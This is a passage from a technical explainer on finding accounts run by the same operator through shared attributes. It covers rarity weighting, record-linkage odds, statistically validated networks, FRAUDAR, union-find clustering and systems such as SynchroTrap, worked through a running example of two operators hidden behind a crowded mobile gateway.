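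*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested windows from ten seconds to a day on reposts from 14 influence operations. Overlapping the windows made hardly any difference, although the method also combined neighbouring windows, which may already have solved much of the problem that overlap addresses. Window length mattered much more. Short windows often produced groups made up almost entirely of the operation's accounts, but for an Armenian and a Venezuelan operation they almost never produced a group in which those accounts were the majority. Longer windows found slower coordination but mixed in more ordinary users. Someone building the graph can't choose the right length in advance without knowing how the operator works.

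Storing times on the edges lets analysts choose the window later. Wu and Chen built the shop's live system with a one-hour window but recorded the gap between the two logins on each edge, so analysts could apply any shorter window without rebuilding the graph. The system also ignored edges more than seven days old. This expiry rule suits addresses but would discard useful evidence from cards. Under any expiry rule, an operator who pauses for long enough can return without a link to the old accounts.

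The running example has no narrow time window and no expiry, so the gateway keeps all 1,000 edges.

### One graph or several layers

A builder can put every type of attribute into one graph or make a separate layer for each, as Ban and Duan do. Separate layers show which type of evidence supports a group, but each layer may show only part of the group. In the example, the card layer joins A, B and C, and the fingerprint layer joins B, C and D. If the operator had varied the prompts so that h1 didn't exist, only a graph with both cards and fingerprints would connect all four.

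Researchers can merge projected layers by taking their union or their intersection. The union keeps every link that appears in any layer, including all of the gateway's links. The intersection keeps only links that appear in every layer. It would drop even the link between B and C, because they share a card, a fingerprint and a hash but no address. In the British election data of Mannocci and colleagues, the union contained 39,646 accounts and the intersection 257.

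The intersection may also miss campaigns that divide their tactics among accounts. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Pacheco and colleagues to five kinds of trace and took the union. They found 11 groups with about 540 accounts in total. No pair of accounts was linked in more than one layer, so an intersection would have found nothing. This may be partly because they kept only the strongest 0.001% of links, which left little chance for a pair to be linked in two layers.

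A third option is to keep the layers separate and use an algorithm that analyzes them together. On data from a Russian influence operation, Mannocci and colleagues found 40 communities of coordinated accounts this way, substantially more than with the union. More communities aren't necessarily better, since an algorithm can split one operator's accounts across several communities. Results also depend on the algorithm. On the British data, another layered method put nearly all the accounts into a few huge clusters.

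### Clustering the graph or its projection

The builder can find connected components directly in the bipartite graph, without the projection. Two accounts that share a value are two steps apart in the bipartite graph and one step apart in the projection, so both graphs give the same groups of accounts. In the example, the bipartite graph has 1,015 edges, compared with 499,509 in the projection.

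Projecting the account-attribute graph onto accounts alone can change which communities are found. *Efficiently inferring community structure in bipartite networks* (2014) recommends avoiding projections whenever possible, because its bipartite method did better in every case tested. One reason is that a projection turns each shared value into a clique, a set of accounts that are all linked to one another. A community algorithm can easily report the clique created by a shared gateway address as a close-knit group, even though the address is all that links its accounts.

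Arthur got less clear-cut results with artificial networks containing four known communities. Algorithms that worked directly on the bipartite graph tended to split the communities. A method that clustered the projections of both sides and then matched the results came closest to the right number of communities. Wu and Chen prefer direct links between accounts because a search needs one step instead of two and it is easier to define how strongly two accounts are connected.

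A service that stores the bipartite graph can make a projection whenever an algorithm needs one. If it stores only the projection, it can't tell later that accounts D and E shared only a phone company's gateway.

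## Weighting links by how rare an attribute is

In the running example, the gateway g1 produces 499,500 of the 499,509 links between accounts. An analyst could delete g1 by hand, but a large service records millions of attribute values, and there is no obvious number of accounts at which a shared value becomes too common to use. A rarity weight makes a cut-off unnecessary, because links through common values stay in the graph but count for less.

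### Three formulas

The oldest formula comes from document search. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, argued that a match on a term found in few documents is worth more than a match on a common one. If we replace documents with accounts and terms with attribute values, a value that d of N accounts used has the weight

ln(N/d)

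This is the inverse document frequency. In tests on three document collections, Spärck Jones got considerably better results with these weights. Searches still needed the common terms to perform well, which is a reason to discount them rather than delete them. Pacheco and colleagues suggest the same weight for account graphs, since it isn't suspicious if many accounts mention the same celebrity.

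Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar wanted to measure how closely two personal home pages were related. They gave each feature that the pages shared the weight

1/ln d

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, adapted this to predict which physicists would write papers together. They compared it with many other measures on five co-authorship networks and found that no measure was clearly best.

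The physicist Mark Newman also studied co-authors, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*. On a paper with 1,000 authors, Newman noted, it is unlikely that all 499,500 pairs know each other. The gateway has exactly the same number of pairs. Newman assumed that a scientist's time is split equally among the d − 1 co-authors of a paper, so each tie has the weight

1/(d − 1)

With all three formulas, a pair that shares several values gets the sum of their weights. In the running example, N is 10,000.

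| Value | d | ln(N/d) | 1/ln d | 1/(d − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2 | 2 | 8.52 | 1.44 | 1 |
| c1, f1, h2 | 3 | 8.11 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| h1 | 4 | 7.82 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| g1 | 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.145 | 0.001 |

The formulas rank the values in the same order but differ greatly in how steeply the weight falls as a value becomes more common. Under inverse document frequency, two commuters who share four gateways of this size would have a stronger link (9.2) than two accounts that share card c1 (8.1). The commuters would need to share seven such gateways to outweigh the card under Adamic-Adar, and 500 under Newman's formula.

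Inverse document frequency also depends on the size of the service. With 10 million accounts instead of 10,000, a gateway with 1,000 users would get a weight of 9.2, which is more than card c1 gets now.

### Why the total weight matters

A single gateway link is weak under every formula, but there are half a million of them. The next table sums the weights over all pairs of accounts, then over account D's links alone.

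| Sum of link weights | ln(N/d) | 1/ln d | 1/(d − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, all pairs | 1,150,000 | 72,300 | 500 |
| Other five values, all pairs | 128 | 14 | 7.5 |
| D's links through the gateway | 2,300 | 145 | 1 |
| D's links through f1 and h1 | 39.7 | 4.0 | 2 |

Community detection methods use sums of link weights like these. Modularity, for example, compares the link weight inside groups with the weight expected by chance. Under inverse document frequency, 98% of D's link weight goes to other users of the gateway, so an algorithm is likely to group D with them rather than with A, B and C. Under Adamic-Adar the share is still 97%. Under Newman's formula, the gateway accounts for only a third of D's link weight.

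Newman's formula has this effect because a value used by d accounts links each of them to d − 1 others with a weight of 1/(d − 1), so it adds a total of 1 to each account's link weight no matter how many accounts use it. The gateway still supplies nearly 99% of the weight in the graph, but that weight is spread over 1,000 accounts.

The steep discount also weakens the links within large campaigns. If an operator pays for 101 accounts with one card, each link through it has a weight of only 0.01, the same as a link through an office address with 101 innocent users. All three formulas have this problem to some degree because they use only the number of accounts and not the kind of attribute.

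Rarity weights also give high scores to values that are rare but meaningless. Mockus (2026), in *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code*, summed log(N/frequency) over names, email addresses and other fields to score about 107 million author identities in software records. A single rare email address could produce a score of about 18, but some rare values were only defaults that users had never changed.

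### From rarity to odds

A weight of 8.11 doesn't tell an investigator whether two accounts probably have the same operator. For that we can borrow from record linkage, the matching of records about one person across files that lack a common identity number. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published its standard theory in 1969. Applied to accounts, it needs two probabilities for a value that one account is known to have used:

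- m is the chance that another account of the same operator also used it.
- u is the chance that a stranger's account used it, where a stranger is anyone other than that operator.

By Bayes' rule, finding the value on a second account multiplies the odds of a common operator by m/u. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weight of the evidence is

log₂(m/u)

The unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds.

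In the simplest version, each kind of attribute has one u. William Winkler of the US Census Bureau developed a frequency adjustment that weights common and rare values differently, so that two records with the surname Smith match less strongly than two that share an unusual surname. For accounts, d/N is a reasonable estimate of u. If m were 1, the weight would be log₂(N/d), which is inverse document frequency with a different base. Robertson similarly concluded that inverse document frequency, often described as a heuristic, is well justified by the probabilistic theory of document search.

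A service would estimate m from operators it has already investigated. We will use an invented figure of 0.5 for every value:

- card c1: log₂(0.5/0.0003) ≈ 10.7 bits
- hash h1: log₂(0.5/0.0004) ≈ 10.3 bits
- gateway g1: log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.3 bits

Suppose an investigator suspects account A and expects its operator to have about one other account among the 10,000. Before the investigator compares any attributes, the odds that account B is the other one are about 1 to 10,000, or −13.3 bits. The shared card adds 10.7 bits, which raises the odds to −2.6 bits, or 1 to 6, so B probably still belongs to someone else. A and B also share the hash, which adds 10.3 bits and brings the total to 7.7 bits, or about 200 to 1 in favour of a common operator.

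For two accounts that share only the gateway, the odds are about 2,000 to 1 against their being related. Inverse document frequency gives each such pair a small positive score, and over half a million pairs these scores add up to 1.15 million. Once the starting odds are included, each pair is rated as probably unrelated. The same calculation also misses the true link between F and G, which have the same operator but share only hash h2, giving odds of 1 to 6.

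The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If the investigator has no suspect and compares every account with every other, there are nearly 50 million pairs, and only nine of them share an operator. That lowers the starting odds to −22.4 bits. The card and hash together now raise the odds to only about 3 to 8, and only B and C, which also share a fingerprint, are a probable match. In practice, the investigator doesn't know how many pairs share an operator and has to guess.

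The full theory also subtracts weight when two records disagree. B used fingerprint f1 and A didn't, which subtracts about one bit and lowers the odds for A and B from 200 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Analysts may prefer to leave this penalty out for accounts, since a missing edge can mean only that the service didn't record the value.

### When attributes are correlated

Adding the bits for the card and the hash assumes that the two are independent, meaning that among accounts that aren't part of the same campaign, those that share a card are no more likely than others to share a prompt. This is often false, because colleagues whose employer pays with one company card may well paste in the same template.

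Suppose half of all strangers who share a card also share a prompt hash. For pairs that share a card, u for the hash is then 0.5 rather than 0.0004. If m is also 0.5, the hash adds log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits, so the odds stay at 1 to 6 instead of rising to 200 to 1.

Fingerprints and IP addresses also tend to match together in offices with identical laptops, so adding their separate weights overstates the link between two accounts. An analyst can measure how often unrelated accounts share both and give the combination a single weight, or count only the strongest of several related matches. Measuring combinations takes a lot of data, since few pairs of unrelated accounts share any particular one.

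### Testing links against chance

Another approach is to keep a link only if chance is unlikely to explain it. This requires no estimate of m. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, imagine that each account draws its values at random, like balls from an urn. If there are M values in total and two accounts used a and b of them, the chance that they share exactly X is

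P(X) = (a choose X) × (M − a choose b − X) / (M choose b)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The p-value is the chance of sharing at least as many values as the two accounts really do.

To apply this to the running example, we need to count the values that only one account used. Suppose each of the 10,000 accounts used ten values in total. That makes 100,000 uses, of which 1,015 are of the six shared values, so there are 98,985 private values and M is 98,991. B and C share three values, and their p-value is

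p ≈ (10 choose 3) × (98,981 choose 7) / (98,991 choose 10) ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹¹

or about one in 11 billion. For a pair that shares two values, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and for a pair that shares one, about 0.001.

A p-value of 0.001 is weak evidence for a link when there are many pairs to test. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) explains that the number of tests is usually so high that many false links would pass without a correction. The strictest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a level of 1% and 50 million pairs, the threshold is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the link between B and C passes, so the correct link between E and F is rejected.

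Tumminello and colleagues also use a milder correction based on the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those kept. Its threshold rises as more links pass. With this correction, the analyst must choose carefully which pairs to count as tests. Counting all 50 million again leaves only B and C. Counting only the 499,509 pairs that share something keeps every link, including all those from the gateway, because each pair has a p-value of about 0.001 or less.

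The filter can remove most links in real data too. Tumminello and colleagues linked films that shared an actor, which gave 2.9 million links. The Bonferroni correction kept 29,281 of them, and the largest connected group fell from 77,193 films to 1,627. As a check, they randomly rewired the links between films and actors, and no link between films passed the correction.

### Keeping popular values popular

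The hypergeometric test treats all values as equally popular, which is a serious weakness for account graphs. For example, D and E share only the gateway, and A and D share only hash h1, yet both pairs get a p-value of 0.001.

For data on genes and organisms, Tumminello and colleagues solved this by testing genes of equal frequency separately. In our example, the gateway is the only value with 1,000 users, so D and E are certain to match when each draws one value from that group, and the p-value is 1. This method needs many values at each level of popularity. The film data had too few, so Tumminello and colleagues ignored the popularity of actors and expected some false links.

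A more general solution is to compare the real graph with shuffled copies, which is the idea behind Silva and colleagues' test. Shuffling keeps each node's degree the same, so the gateway has 1,000 users in every copy. Two given accounts both use it in about 1% of copies, so the p-value for D and E rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, measured how much this matters by comparing the hypergeometric test with the shuffled copies as a benchmark. In a network of organisms that share genes, shuffling validated 882 links. The hypergeometric test validated all of these and 1,185 more. In a network of countries that export the same products, it validated all 672 benchmark links and 860 more. But in a network of ingredients that appear in the same recipes, it missed 80 of the 373 benchmark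 links and validated no extra ones.

The difference depends largely on how unequally popular the shared items are. In a sparse network, the hypergeometric test underestimates the expected overlap by a factor of roughly 1 + ρ, where ρ is the variance of the items' degrees divided by the square of their mean. Catalano and Mantegna report a ρ of 0.87 for the genes, 0.26 for the exports and 0.02 for the recipes. With ten values per account, the running example has a ρ of nearly 10, almost entirely because of the gateway. The hypergeometric test is therefore likely to do badly on a service with crowded IP addresses.

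Shuffling is slow because estimating very small p-values requires a huge number of shuffled copies, about 50 million to test the example's 499,509 links at the 1% level. A faster model preserves the degrees only on average and calculates the probabilities directly. In Catalano and Mantegna's data, it added no false links but found only 604 of the 882 links between organisms and 291 of the 672 between countries. Cimini, Carra and colleagues (2021) found in *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* that different versions of such models disagree at the same significance threshold, but agree much better when each keeps the same proportion of links.

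Even with degrees preserved, A and D also get a p-value of 0.01, because the test counts how many values two accounts share, regardless of which ones. Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by testing a similarity measure that already gives more weight to rare items.

### FRAUDAR

So far we have weighed one pair of accounts at a time. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) instead searches the bipartite graph for a whole group of nodes with unusually dense connections. It targets fake followers and reviews, with users on one side of the graph and the accounts or products they promote on the other. Attribute values can replace those accounts or products.

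FRAUDAR gives any set S of accounts and values the score

score(S) = (total weight of the edges inside S) / (number of nodes in S)

An edge to a value of degree d has the weight 1/ln(d + 5). The 5 prevents division by zero and keeps the weight from varying too much when d is small. Hooi and colleagues rejected the steeper 1/d because the weights of a value's edges would then always sum to 1. A value with a single user would count as much as a card shared by a whole ring, and the search would return isolated edges. An analyst can also add a weight for each node that is suspicious for other reasons.

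In the example, each edge to c1, f1 or h2 weighs 0.48, each edge to h1 weighs 0.46, each edge to c2 weighs 0.51, and each edge to the gateway weighs 0.14. The group of A, B, C and D with their card, fingerprint and hash has a total edge weight of 4.71, which divided by its seven nodes gives a score of 0.67. The gateway with all its users scores 0.14.

Checking every possible set would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose loss reduces the total weight least. At the end, it returns the best-scoring set it passed through. Here is how that goes in the example:

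1. It removes the 8,995 accounts that share nothing, which costs no weight.
2. It removes H and the 997 other accounts whose only shared value is the gateway, at a cost of 0.14 each.
3. It removes the gateway, which by now has only two edges left. The remaining set scores 0.60.
4. It removes G, whose only edge weighs 0.48. The score rises to 0.61.
5. It removes A or D (they tie), and the score falls to 0.58. It never gets above 0.61 again.

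FRAUDAR therefore returns A through F with the two cards, the fingerprint and the two hashes. It removes the gateway and all the innocent customers, but it also leaves out G and puts two operators in one group. It never evaluates A through D on their own, although their score of 0.67 is higher.

FRAUDAR guarantees a score of at least half the best possible one. If the best score is s, every node in the best set must contribute at least s to that set's total weight, or removing the node would raise the average. Just before FRAUDAR removes the first member of the best set, that member still contributes at least s. Because FRAUDAR always removes the node that contributes least, every other remaining node also contributes at least s. Adding up these contributions counts each edge twice, so the average weight per node at that point is at least s/2. In the example, FRAUDAR reached about 90% of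 the best score.

### Camouflage

The weights also protect against camouflage, where an operator adds ordinary activity to make accounts look normal. If accounts A to D start pasting in popular prompts from public tutorials, they add edges to values outside the group but don't change the weights inside it, so the group's score stays at 0.67. If the weight fell with the number of values an account used, the operator could lower the score this way.

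An operator can lower the score by getting strangers to use the group's attribute values. Hooi and colleagues assume this is hard, because a shop that buys fake reviews can't easily attract many honest ones. The assumption is reasonable for payment cards but not for content hashes or VPN addresses. If the operator published the prompt behind h1 and 996 other customers used it, the weight of each edge to h1 would fall from 0.46 to 0.14 and the score from 0.67 to 0.49.

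Hooi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 2009 Twitter graph with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of all possible follows existed. The researchers sampled 125 accounts from each side and mixed them with accounts from outside the group so that labellers didn't know which were which. Among the sampled accounts, 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of outside accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of outside accounts chosen at random. The group was clearly suspicious, but 43% of the sampled followers showed none of these signs, so membership alone would be a poor reason to ban someone.

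FRAUDAR's score is still in use, and *Dupin* (2025) includes it among five representative density measures for fraud detection. However, *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) points out that fraudsters can weaken the signal by synchronizing their actions less closely, which makes their group less dense. For a misuse campaign, this could mean paying for more cards and devices so that fewer accounts share each one.

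Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2019) criticise FRAUDAR in *EnsemFDet* for treating every account in the returned group as fraudulent and for not determining how many groups there are. They usually found several groups of fraudsters exploiting the same promotion at the Chinese online shop JD.com. Their method uses a similar log-weighted score to look for separate dense groups in random samples of the graph.

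In the running example, removing the gateway separates the two operators, because no path then connects A, B, C and D to E and F.

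## Grouping accounts by connected components

The simplest way to cluster accounts is to put two of them in the same group whenever a path of shared values connects them. The groups are the connected components of the graph. In the running example, this gives one group of 1,005 accounts: the two operators' seven accounts, H, and the other 997 customers who used the gateway. Each of the remaining 8,995 accounts forms its own component.

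### Union-find

The usual algorithm for finding components is union-find, which Bernard Galler and Michael Fischer described in 1964. It gives every account a pointer, either to another account in its group or to itself. An account that points to itself is the root of its group. There are two operations:

- Find follows the pointers from an account until it reaches the root. Two accounts are in the same group if find returns the same root for both.
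- Union takes two linked accounts and finds their roots. If the roots differ, it makes the root of the smaller group point to the root of the larger one. If they are the same, it does nothing.

At the start, every account points to itself. For each set of accounts that are all linked to one another, we then pick one account and call union to join it to each of the others. *Concise Clique Covers for Parsimonious Graph Algorithms* (2026) proves that this gives the same components as calling union for every linked pair. A value that d accounts used needs only d − 1 calls, and the six values in the example need 1,009 in total, compared with 499,509 for every linked pair.

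| Value | What union does | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | B and C point to A | {A, B, C} |
| f1 | D points to A | {A, B, C, D} |
| h1 | nothing, since all four have root A | {A, B, C, D} |
| c2 | F points to E | {A, B, C, D}, {E, F} |
| h2 | G points to E | {A, B, C, D}, {E, F, G} |
| g1 | E points to A, then so do H and 997 others | one group of 1,005 |

In the last row, union takes D and E and finds the roots A and E. A's group has four accounts and E's has three, so E now points to A. G still points to E, which leaves it two steps from its root. The next time find starts at G, it also points G straight to A. This is called path compression, and it makes later searches faster for every account along the path.

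If union always puts the smaller group under the larger one, an account's path to its root gets a step longer only when its group at least doubles in size. Ten doublings would make at least 1,024 accounts, so no path in a group of 1,005 can be longer than nine steps. If union sometimes put the larger group under the smaller one, the pointers could form a chain of 1,005 accounts.

Adding path compression makes the running time almost proportional to the number of operations, as Robert Tarjan proved in *Efficiency of a Good But Not Linear Set Union Algorithm* (1975). The time for m find operations is proportional to m × α, where α is the inverse of the Ackermann function. That function grows so fast that α is at most 4 for any realistic number of accounts.

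### Keeping only the strong links

Only the gateway links the two operators' accounts, and that link is weak. Suppose we keep only the pairs of accounts whose summed ln(N/d) weight exceeds 5. This removes every pair that shares only the gateway, because those pairs have a weight of 2.30. The other nine pairs remain, and the components are now {A, B, C, D} and {E, F, G}, which match the two operators exactly. H and the other gateway users are isolated again.

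This procedure is equivalent to an older method called single-linkage clustering. Single linkage starts with every account in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that have the strongest link between them, where only the strongest pair counts. In the example it goes like this:

| Link weight | Merge |
|---|---|
| 24.05 | B and C |
| 16.63 | E and F |
| 15.94 | A and D join B and C |
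| 8.11 | G joins E and F |
| 2.30 | all gateway users and both groups |

Stopping single linkage before the weight falls to 5 gives the same two groups as before. The clusters always match the connected components. Any two accounts with a link above the threshold must be in the same cluster when single linkage stops, because otherwise there would still be a merge to make. So no component is split between clusters. Every merge used a link above the threshold, so no cluster contains more than one component. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* also interprets single linkage in terms of connected components.

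Any threshold from 2.30 to just below 8.11 would have worked here, but the range is that wide because the numbers are invented. Two commuters who shared three such gateways would pass the threshold of 5, and on a service with 10 million accounts, sharing one gateway would be enough. The threshold also slows the work, because the service has to add up the weights for each linked pair of accounts and can't use the shortcut of d − 1 calls per value.

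### Explaining a group and keeping it up to date

Connected components don't depend on the order of processing, so an analyst who reruns the algorithm on the same data will always get the same groups. If union-find had started with the gateway, the accounts would have had different roots but would have been in the same groups.

It is also possible to explain why any account is in its group. The pointers can't do this, because G ends up pointing to A although the two share nothing. But if the service stores the link and the shared value each time union merges two groups, the stored links form a path between any two members. In the example, the path from A to G is:

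A – c1 – B – f1 – D – g1 – E – h2 – G

A reviewer can see from this path that A and G are in the same group only because D and E used the same mobile gateway. The path doesn't always contain the best evidence. A and D also share hash h1, but the path leaves this out because the algorithm had joined them before it reached that value. If the algorithm processes links from strongest to weakest, the weakest link in the stored path between two accounts is as strong as possible.

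Blumenfeld, in *Exploring fraud detection with Neo4j & Graph Data Science*, recommends connected components for fraud detection partly because they are easy to explain. His tutorial for Neo4j, a company that sells graph databases, uses strict rules to link accounts on a payment service. One rule requires two accounts to share a card or device used by no more than ten accounts, plus at least two other identifiers. The largest component among 33,732 accounts had only 175 members. Blumenfeld then labelled every account in a component as a fraud risk if any member had already been flagged, which raised the number of labelled accounts from 241 to 452. He didn't check how many of the 211 additional accounts were fraudulent, so the tutorial doesn't show that the method is accurate.

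When an account starts using a card that other accounts have used, updating the groups takes only one more union operation, which helps services that want to act as soon as someone registers. *FENCE* (Upreti, Thukral and colleagues, 2023) describes how Dream11, a fantasy sports company with over 190 million users, looks for people who open several accounts to collect bonuses. Searching a graph database for a new account's whole component was too slow, so Dream11 computes all the components once a day and stores each account's group in a fast lookup table. When someone registers, the system finds the accounts directly linked to the new one and adds it to their group.

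If a new account is linked to accounts in several groups, it joins the largest group, and a separate job reconciles the groups later. Until then, a new account that connects several small groups can escape detection, because no single group is suspicious enough. Union-find would have merged the groups as soon as the account was added.

Removing a link is much harder. Once union-find has merged two groups, the pointers don't record which accounts came from which group. If an analyst learns that g1 is a mobile gateway, the service has to rebuild the groups without it. It also has to rebuild them when links expire, as Wu and Chen's did after seven days. Rebuilding is fast with union-find, so a service can do it every night.

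### One link is enough

The great weakness of connected components is that a single link can merge two groups of any size. Suppose two unrelated operators have 100 accounts each. That makes 10,000 pairs with one account from each operator. If each pair has only a one in 10,000 chance of a false link, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false link is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

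So even a rule that is almost never wrong about a pair of accounts will probably merge these two operators' accounts. Larger groups have more pairs that could be falsely linked, which is one reason components can suddenly become enormous.

Stanford NLP calls the underlying problem chaining. Each merge depends only on the closest pair, so a cluster can keep extending until the accounts at its two ends are unrelated. NVIDIA's *Single-linkage* advises against the method when small bridges between groups shouldn't cause them to merge. A bridge is a node or edge that joins otherwise separate groups, like the gateway in the example.

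Complete linkage, the opposite method, compares two clusters by their weakest pair, so every two accounts in a cluster must be directly linked above the threshold. In the example, complete linkage would also give {A, B, C, D} and {E, F, G}, and it can't produce long chains. But if an operator replaces the card and device every month, the January and March accounts may share nothing with each other, even though both share something with February's. Complete linkage has to split these accounts, which single linkage can keep together.

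A mistaken merge can have immediate consequences. Dream11 gives each cluster a score between 0 and 1, based partly on its size and whether relatives may be sharing a device. An automated system blocks the accounts in clusters that score above 0.95 at registration, and people review the other clusters.

### SynchroTrap at Facebook

Facebook showed with its SynchroTrap system that single linkage could work on a very large scale if the links were strict enough. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the system, which looked for accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time.

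SynchroTrap recorded each action as an account, a time and an object. The object was the IP address for logins and photo uploads, the page for page likes, the app for app installations, and the followed user for Instagram follows. Two actions by different accounts matched if they had the same object and happened within a set period, such as an hour. SynchroTrap measured the similarity of two accounts as the Jaccard similarity of their sets of actions, usually over a week.

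For example, if two accounts each log in ten times from one address and six of the logins match, their similarity is 6/(10 + 10 − 6) ≈ 0.43. Two unrelated accounts that used the same gateway in the same hour only once would score much lower if they also used it at other times. For actions that an account can take only once per object, such as installing an app, SynchroTrap calculated the similarity across all objects.

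Cao and colleagues chose single linkage because it is equivalent to applying a threshold and taking connected components, which many machines can do in parallel. On a cluster of 200 machines, this clustering took at most about 100 minutes for a week of data. Comparing the accounts beforehand took far longer, partly because some IP addresses had more than 100,000 users a day.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with over 2 million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples by hand to estimate precision, the share of these accounts that were malicious.

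| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook had not previously detected about 1.9 million of the accounts, although it had no other dedicated method to compare with for app installations and photo uploads.

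The high precision applies only to large clusters. Facebook discarded clusters with fewer than 200 accounts because, in its experience, almost all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious. It would have missed both operators in the running example. The reviewers also checked whether each account was malicious, not whether the accounts in a cluster had the same operator, so a cluster that merged two spam campaigns would still have scored 100%.

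Many of the accounts had real owners. Among the reviewed accounts in the app campaigns, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners, and 29% were fake. Banning the accounts would have punished the real owners, so Facebook mostly gave the accounts tests such as CAPTCHAs and cancelled the campaign's actions. Between 5% and 15% of accounts were caught twice, some because the attacker or the owner had passed the test.

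Operators can avoid SynchroTrap by spreading their actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many accounts can use one address without being caught. But with one-hour periods over a week, their formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the proof offers no practical protection. The better argument for SynchroTrap is that spreading out costs operators money and makes it harder to deliver, say, 10,000 likes by a customer's deadline.

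### Merging on hard links first

SynchroTrap treated all links above the threshold alike. The payment-platform study that Liu published in December 2025 uses connected components only for hard links, where one link is most likely to be enough, and a more cautious method for soft links. It has four steps:

1. Union-find merges all accounts connected by hard links into super-nodes.
2. The system adds up the soft links between each pair of super-nodes and ignores those inside a super-node.
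3. An algorithm called LINE gives each super-node a position in space, so that related ones are close together.
4. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups of positions.

In the running example, the cards are hard links, and the fingerprint, hashes and gateway are soft links. The first step merges A, B and C into one super-node and E and F into another. D shares the fingerprint with two accounts in the first super-node and a hash with all three, so its link to that super-node has a weight of 5. G's link to the second super-node has a weight of 2, and D's link to the second super-node, through the gateway, has a weight of 1.

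The correct links are only slightly stronger than the false one. If F had also used the gateway, the false link would have had a weight of 2 as well, because Liu counts each shared attribute equally, however common it is. Sums also grow quickly with the size of the super-nodes. Two companies with 100 accounts each, all behind one office address, would have a link of weight 100 × 100 = 10,000. Liu nevertheless found that adding up the links gave 3–5% higher precision than taking their average or maximum.

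The 25 million accounts became 7.7 million super-nodes, and the number of links fell from 43 million to 21 million. The original data can't have included every link from the most crowded IP addresses, since a single address with 10,000 users would create 50 million links, more than the 43 million in the whole graph.

Of the super-nodes, 68% contained one account, 23% contained two to five, and 9% contained more, up to a maximum of 847. These percentages imply that roughly half of all accounts (44% to 65%) were in super-nodes with more than five accounts, which averaged about 16 to 23 accounts each. Few ordinary customers share a card or phone number with that many others, so either the data contained an unusual number of linked accounts or hard links were joining people who had little to do with each other. Liu acknowledges that families share phone numbers and suggests assigning probabilities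 to hard links in future.

LINE describes each super-node's position with 128 numbers. Half capture direct links, so strongly linked super-nodes are close together. The other half capture shared neighbours, as *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains, so two super-nodes can be close without a direct link. This helps when an operator's accounts never share a device with each other but all share devices with the same third group.

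HDBSCAN is single linkage with a different distance, according to *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (2017). It first measures how far each point is from its kth nearest neighbour, which is called the core distance. The distance between points a and b is then

max(core distance of a, core distance of b, ordinary distance between a and b)

HDBSCAN makes chaining less likely by increasing the distances between points in sparse areas. Suppose a thin line of points, each 1 unit from the next, runs between two dense groups, and distances are adjusted using each point's fifth-nearest neighbour (k = 5). A point in the middle of the line has two neighbours at distance 1, two at distance 2 and the fifth at distance 3, so each step there counts as 3 units instead of 1. Distances inside the dense groups hardly change. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of distances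 and labels the remaining points as noise. An analyst therefore doesn't have to choose a single distance threshold, but does have to set a minimum cluster size, which Liu gives as 2 in one place and 5 in another.

Liu reports that coverage doubled over hard links alone but gives no percentages, so it could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Liu also gives no precision figures for the seven alternatives, which include Louvain community detection, and compares them only in words. For example, Liu says that treating all links equally gives broader coverage than hard links alone but lower precision. The study is good evidence that soft links find accounts that hard links miss, but not of how many innocent customers they bring in.

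The platform runs the system in production and processes new data every four hours. When a new hard link connects two super-nodes, one union operation merges them. Soft links lose about 1% of their weight per day, so their weight halves in 69 days. These incremental updates take less than 15 minutes a day, compared with over two hours for reprocessing everything.

The extra steps make the clusters harder to explain. Two super-nodes may be in the same cluster because LINE put them close together, even if no chain of shared values within the cluster connects them. Liu lists better explanations for analysts and for customers who appeal as future work. For now, analysts review the clusters before the platform takes any action.

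## How one common attribute produces a giant cluster

In the running example, connected components put 1,005 accounts into one group, although only seven belong to the two operators. This group is a giant cluster, a very large group of mostly unrelated accounts joined through common or meaningless attribute values. A giant cluster can form either when one very common value joins all its users at once or when a series of much rarer values joins small groups end to end.

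### Hubs

A hub is an attribute value with a very high degree, such as the gateway g1. A hub's component can contain many accounts that never used it. For example, A, B, C, F and G are in the gateway's component only because other values link them to D or E. If each of the gateway's 1,000 users shared a card with two relatives who never used the gateway, the component would contain 3,000 accounts.

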